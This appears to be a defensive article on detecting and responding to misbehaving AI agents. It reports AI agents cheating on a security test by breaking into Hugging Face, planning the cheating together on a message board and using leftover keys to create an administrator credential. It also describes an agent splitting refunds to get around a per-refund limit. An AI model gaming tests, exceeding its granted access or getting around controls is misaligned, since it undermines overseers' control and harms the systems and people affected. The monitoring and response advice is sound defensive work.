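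The Hugging Face break-in also turned out to have no human attacker; OpenAI's own agents did it while trying to cheat on a security test. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, a monitoring tool had flagged suspicious network scanning on 27 June, two weeks earlier. Responders traced the scanning to agents in the same kind of test and decided not to stop the run. OpenAI now acknowledges that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

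The responders on 27 June correctly traced the alert to OpenAI's own agents, but that didn't establish whether the agents were allowed to do what they were doing. The retailer's staff could make the same mistake if they closed an alert as soon as they saw that the company's own agent had made the call and that there was no strange login or planted text.

Bhushan separates agents that break through a control, as OpenAI's did, from agents that use their existing access in ways nobody intended, as in the British tests. The second kind may never cause a denied call, so staff have to compare what the agent did with what it was asked to do. Overreach is a fourth possible cause when the retailer investigates a strange call. It would look much like a poisoned model in the log, since the person is genuine and no document asks for the action. Unlike a poisoned model's behavior, though, overreach would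 also appear when investigators replay the conversation with a clean model, and the action would usually serve the customer's request in some way.

Impossible tasks seem to make this more likely. OpenAI's test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board where they planned their cheating. At the retailer, an agent that owes a customer £250 but can refund only £200 at a time might try two refunds of £125. Staff who see that alert should check whether the agent had a permitted way to finish the job, such as handing the customer to a colleague.

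Both tests used strong models under unusual conditions, with safeguards switched off, so they don't show how often a customer service agent would overstep.

### What companies can see, and how to find the gaps

Many companies couldn't do the investigations described here. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Of these, 84% said they could see how their AI systems access data and other systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. The survey also found that 70% let AI take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier.

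The sponsor was probably Illumio, a security company whose vice-president comments on the results. Illumio sells products that limit which systems can reach each other, so it benefits if companies worry about this. People may also overstate what they can audit, in which case the true figure is below 49%. According to Cross, a survey of 501 US professionals by IRONSCALES, another security company, found that most firms using agents had already had a security incident involving an agent.

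Two public lists can help a company find attacks that its monitoring would miss. MITRE ATLAS, from a US non-profit research organisation, catalogues the techniques attackers use against AI systems. *Towards Secure MLOps* matches these techniques to each phase of the training pipeline and adds evidence from other research and real incidents where the catalogue has gaps. OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, first published in December 2025, covers agents in use. Cross cites Obsidian Security's warning that traditional monitoring often misses privilege escalation by agents because the agents' credentials are valid throughout.

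The retailer could list each technique in a spreadsheet with the log entry that would show the attempt, the alert that would fire and the person who would receive it. Any empty cell would mark a gap in detection or response. For a poisoned model, the alert might fire when the refund rate changes after an update. For a stolen identity, it might fire when a new account link is followed by a sensitive request. A full spreadsheet shows only that somebody has thought about each attack, so staff also need to stage harmless attempts and check that the alerts arrive.

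### Responding to an attempt

When an alert looks real, the retailer should first revoke access. The payment system can reject the agent's login within seconds, even if nobody yet knows what went wrong. Staff should also cancel the suspect user's sessions and account links, and replace every key that the agent could have read, because other agents may find and use those keys later. OpenAI's report describes this happening on 19 July, when agents from another model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left in a cache and used it to make themselves a new administrator credential.

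Next, staff should **stop the agent** and take over its conversations. They may not be sure the alert is real, so they need a rule about how long to wait. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. An agent that moves money may need a shorter limit. Somebody must also be available to enforce the limit. The Hugging Face intrusion spread over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

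The retailer then has to **preserve evidence** before anyone repairs the system. Staff should copy the model, the logs, the system prompt, the policy library and the agent's saved memories to protected storage. On 5 July, OpenAI took a compromised server offline but kept its storage, so investigators could still examine it.

A large incident can produce more evidence than people can read. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events and used language models to reconstruct the sequence in hours. The safety filters on the commercial models it tried first blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator's material from an attacker's. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own machines, and advises other companies to have such a model ready. SANS adds that some of the events contained misleading material the agents had produced, so rebuilding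 from known clean copies is safer than relying on a perfect account of what they did.

Finally, staff should **reverse the actions**. They can search the log for every call involving the same login, document or model version, because the customer who complained may not be the only victim. They can easily restore a payout account if the log contains the old number. Refunds that have already reached a fraudster may be unrecoverable, and the retailer will have to repay the customers. Staff should also delete any accounts or permissions that the agent created, and keep the affected tickets out of the next training run.

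The retailer can then reconnect the agent in stages, starting with read-only tools. Before it restores the refund tool, it should replay the original attempt on the repaired system and confirm that the rules deny the call and the right person receives the alert.
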